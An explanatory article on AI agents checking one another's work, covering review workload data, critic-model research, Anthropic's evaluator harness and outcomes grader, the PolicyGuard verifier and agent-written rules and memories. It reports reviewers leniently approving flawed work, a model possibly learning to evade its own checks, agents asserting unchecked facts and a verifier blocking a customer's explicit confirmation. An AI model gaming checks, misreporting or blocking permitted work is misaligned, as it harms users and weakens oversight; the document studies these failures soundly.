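# AI agents that review one another's work against stored notes and rules: how it works, what it catches and where it fails

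## What does it mean for agents to check one another's work, and why is it done?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a search engine. Agents now write most of the code at some software companies, and elsewhere they draft documents and do research. They produce more than people can read carefully, so developers have other agents check the output. An agent that checks another agent's work is called the reviewer, and the agent that did the work is called the worker. The reviewer either reports findings, each describing one problem, or gives a verdict of pass or fail.

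On larger jobs, an agent called the orchestrator divides the work among other agents, called subagents, and collects the results. Each subagent has its own instructions and its own context window, which is the text a model has in front of it at one time. A model cannot use anything outside that window, so an agent in a new session has no access to earlier decisions unless they are loaded into it. Agents therefore keep stored notes, which are files of plans, decisions and past mistakes that they write and later reread. Reviewers check output against standards, which are rules that teams write and keep in a rules file (often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) or in a rubric, a list of criteria that the reviewer scores or marks as met or not met.

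In *AI Wrote More Code. Who Reviews It?*, an article in the newsletter Strategize Your Career, a software engineer describes one such check. A reviewer agent compared a piece of the engineer's code with JSON-RPC, a public standard for how one program asks another to run a function, and found that the code lacked fields the standard requires. The engineer had already read the code but missed this because they hadn't read enough of the standard to know which fields it required. The agent reported the place in the code, the names of the missing fields and the relevant section of the standard, so a quick read was enough to confirm the problem. The engineer thought a person should decide whether a team fixes such a mismatch or lives with it.

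### More code, the same hours for reading it

The same engineer complains that AI has made code much easier to produce but hasn't given people any more time to inspect it. Companies describe the same problem. The AI developer Anthropic says in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announces a review product, that its code output per engineer tripled in a year and review became a bottleneck. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, because they had no product to sell and followed one company's records for more than two years.

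In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into that code. A study by He and colleagues covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

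| Measure in the study by He and colleagues | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
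| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |

The load per reviewer doubled, and most of the increase was approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, so careful human reading per person hardly changed. The percentages also understate the growth in code merged without human review. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so their number grew to roughly nine times what it was. This figure is approximate because the two baselines may not match to the month.

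Careful human review did not get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company kept pace by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

Rough measures of quality changed little. The merge rate fell by six points, which He and colleagues describe, a little generously, as essentially flat, but AI-labelled pull requests merged as often as others once they controlled for author, month and size. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change ("reverts") declined slightly. Developers who made AI-labelled changes opened more bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin.

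He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, not that the AI reviewers did the job as well as people had. The study did not measure how many real defects the AI reviewers caught. Counts of reverts and quick follow-up fixes miss defects that surface later and code that has become harder to maintain. A revert requires somebody to notice the problem, and fewer people were looking. The company was also a favourable case, with many new code repositories and no cap on spending for AI tools. The study does establish that human attention was the scarce resource and that the company responded by changing who reads the code.

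### The older idea: AI that helps people supervise AI

Using AI to check AI predates coding agents and began as a way to train models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a method in which a person rates what an agent does, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the agent trains to earn high predicted ratings. This method stops working once the person can no longer judge the result. Under the paper's proposal, recursive reward modelling, a person trains agent A₁ on a task simple enough to judge unaided, then uses A₁ to help judge A₂, and so on. If an agent writes a novel, for example, the assistants would summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues warned that the person must assess every aspect of the task, because training may push a neglected aspect in any direction.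 They left open whether an assistant's mistakes grow or shrink at the next step.

Experiments at OpenAI then tested the simplest kind of assistance, a written critique. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in ChatGPT's coding answers. Model critics caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent around fifty minutes on each example. The critics also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false claims. The code samples were short,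 and none required the critic to look through several files.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to that research prototype, a reviewer that can search a whole code repository, run the code and follow guidelines in an AGENTS.md file. It reviews every pull request at OpenAI. In the 2018 proposal and the assistance experiments that followed, a person read the critique and made the final judgement, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests ended up with no human reviewer. The earlier results are therefore good evidence for people with AI assistance, but much weaker evidence for AI review without a person making the final judgement.

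### Is checking easier than doing?

Having agents check one another's work assumes that checking work is usually easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues assumed this for many tasks, though not all, and supported it with an analogy from mathematics. With known methods, finding a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once can take time that grows exponentially with the number of towns, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. Problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly form the class NP, and those it can also solve quickly form the class P. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. The analogy is suggestive, but NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it doesn't show how much ordinary work is easier to check than to do.

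Finding bugs in code looks like a good case. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a model that points out possible bugs, which a person can confirm much more easily than find. Trębacz and colleagues similarly argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, whereas a reviewer can usually reject one with a few well-aimed checks. Their reviewer found a large share of the serious problems in their test set with only a small fraction of the computing budget used for the writing. The set included only problems that people had already confirmed, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewer would catch problems that nobody had found.

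This advantage applies only to problems that somebody reports. If a reviewer reports three problems, a person can check those three places in the code, but if it reports none, the person has to repeat the review to confirm that the code is sound.

For other work, checking can be harder than producing. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence but testing it would take years. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a more formal reason. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce that answer can check someone else's by comparing the two. If it has many correct answers, the producer can choose an easy one, but the checker has to judge whatever arrives,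 including borderline answers. Checking is still easy when there is a simple test. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but recognising one is trivial. Most of what agents produce, such as programs and research summaries, has many acceptable versions and no such test.

Measurements on models do not settle whether checking work is easier than doing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve very hard mathematics problems and then check their own solutions step by step. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. But a checker that approved every step would agree with the human graders on exactly the steps that were right, so its score would equal the share written correctly. The models did better than that, but this does not show that checking was easier than solving.

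### Better output, less reading, and assurance

People set up agent review for three purposes, which they tend not to distinguish. They may want better output, with fewer defects. They may want to spend less human time on reading. Or they may want assurance, meaning grounds for believing that the agents do what people intended, even where nobody looks, and that training has not taught them to evade the checks. McAleese and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they separate self-correction, in which a model uses critique to improve its own answer, from work that helps a human judge assess the answer.

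Achieving one of these purposes doesn't guarantee the others. At the company with the doubling target, people commented on a much smaller share of the changes, so they plainly did less reading per change. It is unknown whether the output got better, and the records contain nothing about assurance. In the OpenAI experiment with hidden bugs, the contractors judged answers more thoroughly with a critic's help, but they had to read the critique as well as the answer, and they rejected many of its comments.

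The purposes also call for different reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let their deployed reviewer miss some real problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers stop using a tool that raises too many. For checks during training, they prefer a reviewer that catches as many potential mistakes as possible, because no developer has to read the false alarms. The deployed setting saves people's time but is a poor choice for somebody who wants assurance, because missed problems matter most to that person.

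OpenAI's own figures show how hard it is to get evidence of assurance. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which suggests that many comments are useful and that the output improves. But the same model writes and reviews the code, so they also watch for signs that it has learned to get around its own checks. They concede that there is no clean direct measurement of this, so they compare how often a comment leads to a change: 46% of the time on pull requests written entirely by their agent and 53% on those written by people. They take this to mean that oversight has not meaningfully weakened. However, both percentages count only problems the reviewer raised, so they exclude any mistake the model makes when writing and overlooks when reviewing.

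## How does a review by subagents run, step by step?

Suppose a company sells a subscription for $19.99 a month and wants its billing program to refund the unused days when a customer cancels. A developer gives the job to an orchestrator, which starts one subagent to write the code and another to review it. The company's rules file requires the program to store all money as whole cents, so $19.99 becomes 1999. The rule exists because most programming languages store decimal fractions in binary, which can't represent 0.1 exactly. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 typically gives 0.30000000000000004, and over thousands of invoices such errors can stop the accounts from balancing.

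### From the brief to a decision

The orchestrator first writes a brief for the worker. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends that a brief contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. Anthropic's early briefs were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that brief, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

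The billing brief includes the name of the refund function, an instruction to leave other code alone, a request for a list of changed files and the location of the rules file. A subagent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the orchestrator can pass it only the text of the brief. Any decision the worker needs must therefore be in that text or in a file the worker can find.

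The worker writes a function that multiplies 19.99 by the share of the month left. For a customer with 20 of 30 days remaining, it returns about 13.3267. The tests pass because they compare amounts only to the nearest cent, and the worker reports that the job is done.

The orchestrator now briefs the reviewer, giving it the original request, the list of changed files, the location of the rules file and a format for findings. It leaves out the worker's conversation. The reviewer has tools for reading and searching files but none for editing them, so it cannot change the code it is checking. It searches the rules file for anything about money, finds the rule on whole cents, and follows the refund from the function to the place where the program saves it. It returns this finding:

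> Line 42 of refunds.py returns the refund as a decimal number of dollars (about 13.3267 with 20 of 30 days left), but the rules file requires whole cents. Line 118 of ledger.py saves the value without converting it.

The orchestrator can confirm this by reading two lines of code and one rule. It receives only the reviewer's final message and can't see which files the reviewer opened, so the brief should also ask for a list of what the reviewer checked. Anthropic's software labels a report as partial if the reviewer hits its step limit, so that an unfinished review doesn't look like a clean one.

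The orchestrator accepts the finding and sends it to the worker, which calculates 1999 × 20 / 30, gets 1332.67 and rounds down to 1332. On the second pass, the reviewer confirms that the function returns a whole number but reports that the rules file has no rule for rounding. Rounding down keeps two thirds of a cent for the company, while rounding to the nearest cent gives the customer 1333. Neither agent has a basis for choosing, because the choice depends on what the company owes its customers. The orchestrator asks the developer, who chooses the nearest cent. The worker corrects the function, and the orchestrator adds the decision to the rules file for the next reviewer.

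In this example, the orchestrator decides whether a finding is valid and when the work is finished, so the reviewer can't block anything. The developer sees only one question from the exchange and would never have heard of the finding about decimals if the orchestrator had dismissed it.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic published an account by its engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran of a system that builds whole web applications from a request of one to four sentences. Developers call such a system a harness, meaning the software around a model that starts the agents, passes material between them and determines when they stop. Rajasekaran had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. He found it far easier to make a separate reviewer sceptical than to make a worker critical of its own work. He calls the worker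 the generator and the reviewer the evaluator.

He started with web page design, where no test can settle whether the result is good. He wrote four criteria: coherence, originality, technical execution and usability. He gave the first two more weight because the model already did well on the others. He also gave the evaluator scored examples so that its scores would match his taste. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, tried it out and wrote a critique for the generator. A run took five to fifteen rounds and up to four hours.

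Scores generally rose from round to round, though Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first drafts, which no evaluator had yet seen, were noticeably better than pages the model made without the criteria. So some of the improvement came from giving the generator the criteria in advance, which takes almost no time compared with hours of review.

For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner to expand the short request into a product description. The planner leaves out most technical detail, because a mistake at that stage would spread into everything the generator built. The generator then works in "sprints", each covering one feature. Before each sprint, it proposes what to build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, by his colleagues Prabaker and Wilson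 (2026), describes an evaluator that objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. The agents exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract".

The generator writes code only after that. The evaluator uses the running application as a customer would, and tests the server's responses and the contents of the database. It grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion has a minimum score. If the work falls short on any of them, the sprint fails and the evaluator sends the work back with detailed findings.

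Agreeing on the contract first gives the evaluator specific statements to test, whereas the original request may have been a single vague sentence. It also lets the worker help write the standard for its own work, and the contract will omit any requirement that both agents overlook.

Rajasekaran tested the harness by asking it for a retro video game maker. The planner specified 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the level editor alone contained 27 criteria. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of his post, includes some of the evaluator's findings. The rectangle fill tool placed tiles only at the two ends of the drag. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" in the web address as a frame number. Prabaker and Wilson report that a bug like the second one had passed the unit tests, which are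 small automatic tests of separate pieces of code.

The harness took about six hours and $200. A single agent with the same model and prompt took 20 minutes and $9, according to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, another summary of the post. In the single agent's game, characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a playable game, though Rajasekaran got stuck at a wall too high to jump.

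This is one pair of runs, judged by the person who designed the harness. The expensive run also had a planner and far more computing time, so the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed. A single agent with the same $200 budget might have fixed the keyboard too. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) separates the effects of planning and checking: planning may help an agent complete a task, while a check afterwards may reduce how often an incorrect result passes as complete.

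Rajasekaran reports that, before tuning, the evaluator found real problems but then argued that they weren't serious and approved the work. The hard thresholds didn't prevent this, because the evaluator also set the scores. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs.

To tune the evaluator, he read its logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from his, and rewrote its instructions to address them. After several rounds its grading seemed reasonable to him, but it still missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features. The harness therefore reduced the human attention needed during the build only after somebody had studied the evaluator's logs at length.

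He later simplified the harness when Anthropic replaced the model he was using, Opus 4.5, with Opus 4.6. The newer model could work coherently for over two hours without sprints, so he dropped them and had the evaluator check the application after the build instead of after each feature. The evaluator was now unnecessary for tasks the new generator already did reliably, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music-production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without recording sound. But it could not hear the music, and Prabaker and Wilson report that the people who listened thought the music was poor.

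How useful a reviewer is depends on how hard the task is for the current worker, so a team has to test this again with each new model. Rajasekaran first tried cutting the harness back all at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time.

### The outcomes grader in Claude Managed Agents

Rajasekaran's harness was an experiment, but Anthropic soon offered a simpler arrangement to customers. Claude Managed Agents is a service that runs agents on Anthropic's computers, and in May 2026 the company added a feature called outcomes. The customer describes the desired result to the worker and supplies a rubric. When the worker finishes a draft, the service starts a grader with a separate context window, so that the worker's reasoning doesn't influence it. (How much this separation helps is a question for a later section.)

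The grader judges each criterion and sends an explanation of any failures to the worker, which revises the draft. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Define outcomes*, the process allows three rounds by default and 20 at most. If the grader still finds faults in the last round, the worker gets one final turn with no further check. The unapproved files remain available, so the customer needs to look at the recorded result before using them. The customer sees the grader's explanation but not the reasoning behind it.

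In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) work through one example run from start to finish. The worker had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars, covering seven topics and citing at most six sources with exact quotations. The rubric required the grader to open every cited page, search for the quotation and decide whether it supported the claim.

The grader rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for the fees that utilities charge for peak power use, and because it cited a news article for a charging company's net loss when the rubric required the company's official annual or quarterly report. The worker added a figure and found a document on the US financial regulator's website, but the grader rejected that document because it was a press release that the company had filed with the regulator. The worker then cited the income statement from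 the annual report, and the grader approved the brief. The whole process took about 13 minutes.

The approved version is still flawed, because the quotation supporting the net loss includes only the heading of the income statement, with the dates and the unit of currency, not the loss itself. The rubric required the quoted passage itself to support the claim, so on a strict reading the grader should have rejected the brief a third time. Nowicki and Bhat don't mention the flaw.

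They warn that a grader tends to approve everything by default. If the rubric asks only whether the brief covers peak-power fees, the grader can find a paragraph on the subject and pass it without opening a source. Asking for a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs makes the grader find a number. They also recommend anticipating the worker's shortcuts. For example, their rubric forbids the grader from accepting a copy of a page on another site, because a worker could otherwise replace a dead link with an unreliable reprint.

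The rubric can also come from stored notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a writing service called Spiral, whose grader scores each draft against the publisher's editorial principles and the user's style. The service retrieves both from memory and returns only drafts that pass. The same announcement introduced "dreaming", in which an agent revises stored memories between sessions, so a grader may apply standards that another agent has edited.

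Anthropic reports that agents using outcomes had success rates up to 10 points higher than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. On its internal benchmarks, it reports gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. These are the company's figures for a product it sells, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, the starting success rates or the extra cost. It also doesn't separate the effect of the grader from that of the rubric, and Rajasekaran's first drafts suggest that written criteria can help before any review.

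### PolicyGuard: a check before each change

A customer-service agent that cancels the wrong flight does damage immediately, whereas a draft can be revised before it harms anyone. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, June 2026) describes a reviewer, called a verifier, placed between the agent and the company's database. The verifier runs whenever the agent tries to change data, for example by booking a flight or issuing a travel voucher, but not when the agent only looks up information.

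Before the system goes into use, a language model turns the company's written policy into a checklist for each type of change. When the agent attempts a change, the verifier receives the proposed action, the full policy, the checklist and the conversation with the customer. It marks each requirement on the checklist as met or not met, then passes or blocks the action. If it blocks the action, it sends the agent a message of one to three sentences naming the missing step, such as asking the customer to confirm the booking. The agent can complete that step and try again. The checklist is advisory, so the verifier can still pass an action with an unmet item if the full policy doesn't require that item in the situation.

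The verifier needs the conversation because many of the rules depend on it. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the 43 requirements in an airline's policy depended on the conversation or on earlier lookups. They also tested a verifier without the checklist. In the 104 runs where the agent was supposed to make a change, it succeeded 26% of the time when the verifier had the conversation and never when it didn't.

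They also give a mathematical account of this loss. Let A be the proposed action, H everything that happened before it, and p the probability, given both, that the action complies with the policy. A guard that sees only A must give the same score to identical actions whatever came before them. If the penalty is the squared difference between the score and the truth (1 for compliant, 0 for not), the lowest average penalty such a guard can achieve is

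E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The term on the left is the penalty that even a perfect reader of the full history would incur. The variance on the right is the extra penalty for not seeing the history. Suppose an agent submits the same booking many times, and the customer has confirmed it in half of the cases. A verifier that reads the conversation can judge every case correctly. A guard that sees only the booking does best by scoring every case 0.5, which gives an average penalty of 0.25.

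Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the agent should refuse a forbidden request, and in the other 26 it should make a change after following the required steps. A task counts as a success only if the agent gets it right in all four attempts. The agent and verifier always used the same model, so a stronger verifier could not explain the gains. The table also includes ToolGuard, an earlier system that checks actions with ordinary code and has no access to the conversation.

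| Model | No verifier | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Refusal tasks: no verifier → PolicyGuard | Change tasks: no verifier → PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 18 → 24 of 24 | 5 → 5 of 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 23 → 24 of 24 | 13 → 15 of 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 18 → 24 of 24 | 6 → 6 of 26 |

Almost all of the gain comes from refusals. The verifier very reliably stopped forbidden changes but did little to help the agents complete legitimate ones. GPT 5.4 still completed only 5 of 26 legitimate tasks consistently. Across the three models, the overall gain is statistically significant, but the change in legitimate tasks is not.

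The results in other industries are much weaker. GPT 5.4's score rose from 59.6% to 60.5% on 114 retail tasks and from 19.3% to 20.2% on 114 telecom tasks, a gain of one task in each. These gains show little beyond the absence of obvious harm, though Kang and colleagues take them as evidence that the method transfers. In telecom, the agent with PolicyGuard still succeeded on only 9 of the 88 tasks classed as refusals.

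In airline tasks where the right outcome was a change, the verifier also blocked 41% of attempts with GPT 5.4, 36% with Sonnet 4.6 and 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these blocks may have been correct, because an agent may try to book before the customer has agreed. The verifier should then block the attempt, and the agent should ask the customer and try again. Kang and colleagues did not count the wrong blocks, but they examined some. In one, a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini verifier blocked the change because the reply wasn't literally "yes". The agent completed this task in all four attempts without a verifier, but only once with one.

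In another case the verifier required an agent to make a formal offer of insurance, with its price and benefits, to a customer who had already declined it. That demand matches an error the researchers found when they compared the checklist with the airline's policy by hand. The checklist had turned several descriptive facts into things the agent must tell the customer. It also omitted one rule and gave some passengers three free bags instead of four. These errors remained after a language model had reviewed the checklist for such mistakes.

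The verifier sometimes passed actions it should have blocked. It accepted one agent's claim that a gift card held enough money and another's claim that a flight existed, though no lookup supported either. The airline's database rejected both actions, so no harm followed. The verifier does not check promises, so an agent that tells a customer a refund is coming, without issuing one, never triggers a review.

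Kang and colleagues also replaced the GPT 5.4 verifier with a cheaper model, GPT 5.4-mini, while keeping the full model as the agent. Overall success fell from 58% to 52%, still above the 46% without a verifier. Correct refusals fell from 24 to 22. The cost per run dropped by about 13%, and the typical check took 2.6 seconds instead of 7.9. A task took 32.8 seconds on average, almost the same as without a verifier. The full-size verifier added only about a fifth to the cost of running GPT 5.4, whereas Rajasekaran's harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because PolicyGuard judges one proposed action at a time and Rajasekaran's evaluator had to explore a whole application.

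### Before or after the action, advice or veto, one reviewer or several

Checking an action before it runs makes most sense when the action is hard to undo. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) applies this idea to the commands that agents run on a computer, using an ordinary program as the checker. If an agent tries to run a command with an option that doesn't exist, the checker rejects it and returns the reason. It also rejects actions that contain too little information to check. For example, an instruction to insert text after line 12 of a file doesn't specify what line 12 should contain, so if the lines have moved, the text would go into the wrong place without any error message. The design protects against an agent's mistakes but not against an agent that deliberately games the check.

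Checking beforehand has its own limit, because the reviewer sees what the agent intends to do but not the result. Rajasekaran's evaluator could find the faulty fill tool only by using it. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) describes a compromise in which a verifier checks the result of each tool call right after it runs and reports any failure to the planner. This catches an error before the agent builds on it, but too late to stop a payment that the call has already sent.

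Designs also differ in whether the reviewer can stop the work. The billing reviewer could only advise, while PolicyGuard and the thresholds in Rajasekaran's harness act as vetoes. A veto protects against a worker or orchestrator that ignores good findings, but it also enforces bad ones, as happened to the customer who wrote "Yes, I confirm". *PolicyGuide* (2026) combines advice with a veto. Its verifier gives the agent guidance before each reply to the customer, which may prevent the agent from proposing a bad action. If the agent still attempts an unauthorised change, the system removes the first such attempt in that turn and the verifier gives new guidance. A veto also needs a rule for unresolved disagreements. The outcomes grader stops after the last permitted round, while the orchestrator in the billing example took the open question to a person.

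All three deployed or tested designs described above use one reviewer at a time, but a team can use several. In its documentation, Anthropic suggests running separate reviewers for code style, security and test coverage at the same time. In the billing example, one reviewer could check that the rules on money were followed while another checked whether a customer could trigger a refund on somebody else's account. Each would have a narrower job, and the review would take only as long as the slowest reviewer. The orchestrator would then have to merge their reports and resolve any contradictions, and each extra reviewer would add to the cost.

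More reviewers don't necessarily give better judgements. When Anthropic built its research system, it tried several judges to grade different qualities of an answer, such as accuracy and completeness. A single judge that scored everything in one call was the most consistent and agreed best with people. But that test only covered grading finished research answers. Specialists may still be worth using for finding defects, because a security reviewer can report a problem that a general reviewer never looked for.

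## Where do the notes and standards come from, and how far can they be trusted?

In the billing example, a developer decided how to round refunds, and the orchestrator wrote the decision into the rules file for every later worker and reviewer. Other standards exist before the work starts, such as the four design criteria Rajasekaran wrote for his evaluator. Teams also turn review comments into rules so that nobody has to repeat them on every change. Agents increasingly write rules themselves, either after reading a repository or from their own past sessions, and many coding agents have a built-in command that writes a rules file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories that include one.

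A mistake in a standard can do more damage than a mistake in the code. Agents load the rules file at the start of every session, so a bad rule can affect every later change and every review of it, whereas a bug in one function affects whatever uses that function.

### OpenAI's repository with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that gave agents almost complete control of both the work and the standards. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that no person would write any code in it. Codex, the company's coding agent, produced everything, including the first AGENTS.md file. Five months later the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team began with three engineers and later grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.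 Lopopolo estimates that the work would have taken about ten times as long by hand.

An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change and reviews it. Codex then asks other agents for reviews and responds to their comments, repeating this until they all approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents now do almost all the reviewing. Codex often merges its own changes, and few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo concedes that this would be irresponsible in a slower project, but argues that when agents produce so much, correcting a mistake slows the work less than waiting for a person. That argument is reasonable for mistakes that somebody notices and can undo. The account gives no figures for defects, and OpenAI sells Codex, so it is evidence that a team can work this way for five months but weak evidence of how good the reviews were.

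The team first put all its guidance into one big AGENTS.md file, which failed for four reasons. The file took up so much of the context window that it crowded out the task, the code and the relevant documents, so agents missed important constraints. So many instructions were marked as important that agents couldn't tell which ones mattered, and they copied whatever patterns they found nearby. People stopped maintaining the rules as they went out of date, and agents couldn't tell which still applied. One long block of text is also hard to check with a program, which made it difficult to find parts that were stale or had no owner.

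The replacement is an AGENTS.md file of about 100 lines that serves as an index. It points to separate documents on subjects such as architecture, security and product requirements, and an agent opens only those it needs. The index of design documents records whether each has been verified. Plans for complex work include a log of decisions, and another document grades the quality of each part of the product. Programs check that the documents are current and correctly linked. A "doc-gardening" agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them.

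The code still deteriorated, because Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Then they wrote "golden principles", mechanical rules for keeping the code consistent. One is to use shared helper functions instead of writing new ones, and another is to check the structure of incoming data instead of guessing it. Background agents now search for code that breaks these principles, update the quality grades and propose fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute. The team also turns review comments and users' bug reports into new documentation, or into programs that enforce a rule when documentation isn't enough.

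Most of these rules therefore begin with something a person noticed. But the engineers always have Codex write the fix, so their complaints reach later reviewers in an agent's wording. An engineer who doesn't read the new rule can't be sure it matches what they meant.

Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the architecture of a fully agent-written system will stay coherent over years, where human judgement helps most, or how the arrangement will change as models improve. He also warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment in tools and structure.

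### Notes that agents write from their own sessions

The dreaming feature revises an agent's memories between sessions without needing a person to notice what should change. According to Anthropic, it runs on a schedule and searches past sessions and stored memories for recurring mistakes, ways of working that several agents have arrived at and preferences that a team shares. The customer can let it update the memories automatically or approve the changes first.

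The published evidence for dreaming is thin. Harvey, a legal software company, reports that its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming in its own tests. A sixfold rise means the agents had completed at most about 17% of the tasks before. The lessons they remembered included workarounds for particular file types, so much of the gain may have come from removing a few specific obstacles. When several agents arrive at the same way of working, it may also be a shortcut, and a memory that recommends it would spread the shortcut.

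*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to decide which lessons an agent should keep. In one example, a web agent learns to edit the first row after filtering a table. If the next table is ordered differently, the agent edits the wrong row. A better search of the memories would not prevent this, because the lesson looks relevant to the new task.

After each task, MemGuard has a language model, the verifier, read what the agent did and the feedback the agent could see, such as error messages and public test results. The verifier scores the attempt from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria: whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions ran properly and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. MemGuard uses the probability that the verifier assigns to each possible score, converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages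 them:

R = ¼ Σⱼ Σᵥ pⱼ(v) × (v − 1)/4

Here pⱼ(v) is the probability of score v on criterion j. Suppose the verifier gives equal probability to 4 and 5 on three of the criteria, so each is worth 0.875. The remaining criterion is whether the lesson applies elsewhere, and the verifier gives a 2 with probability 1, which is worth 0.25. The average is about 0.72. A memory becomes active only if R is at least 0.70 and a separate measure of confidence is at least 0.60. This lesson would pass the first threshold even though it hardly applies anywhere else, so only the confidence measure could keep it inactive. In doubtful cases, the verifier rereads the attempt, focusing on the evidence and the risks.

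MemGuard then stores the score, confidence, verdict and time of the check with the memory. When a new task begins, it favours memories that are relevant, well verified and recent and have been useful before, and marks down those that are stale or conflict with others. It also merges duplicates and archives weak or outdated records. It stores lessons from failed attempts separately and gives them to the agent as warnings.

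Wang and colleagues compared this with having no memory and with ReasoningBank, an earlier system that also draws lessons from successes and failures. They also tested a simple filter, which uses the verifier once to decide whether to store a lesson and then discards the verdict. The table gives their average results for four models.

| Benchmark | No memory | ReasoningBank | One-time filter | MemGuard |
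|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 58% | 62% | 63% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real repositories) | 74% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 43% | 49% | 53% | 56% |
| Mind2Web (correct steps on websites) | 40% | 43% | 45% | 48% |

MemGuard scored highest with every model on every benchmark. Keeping the verdict added about 2.5 points on average over the one-time filter, so most of the gain over no memory came from having reasonably well-chosen memories. But with one of the models, Qwen-3.5-Plus, removing upkeep lowered scores by 3.7 to 6.4 points, while removing the check before storage lowered them by 2.7 to 5.6.

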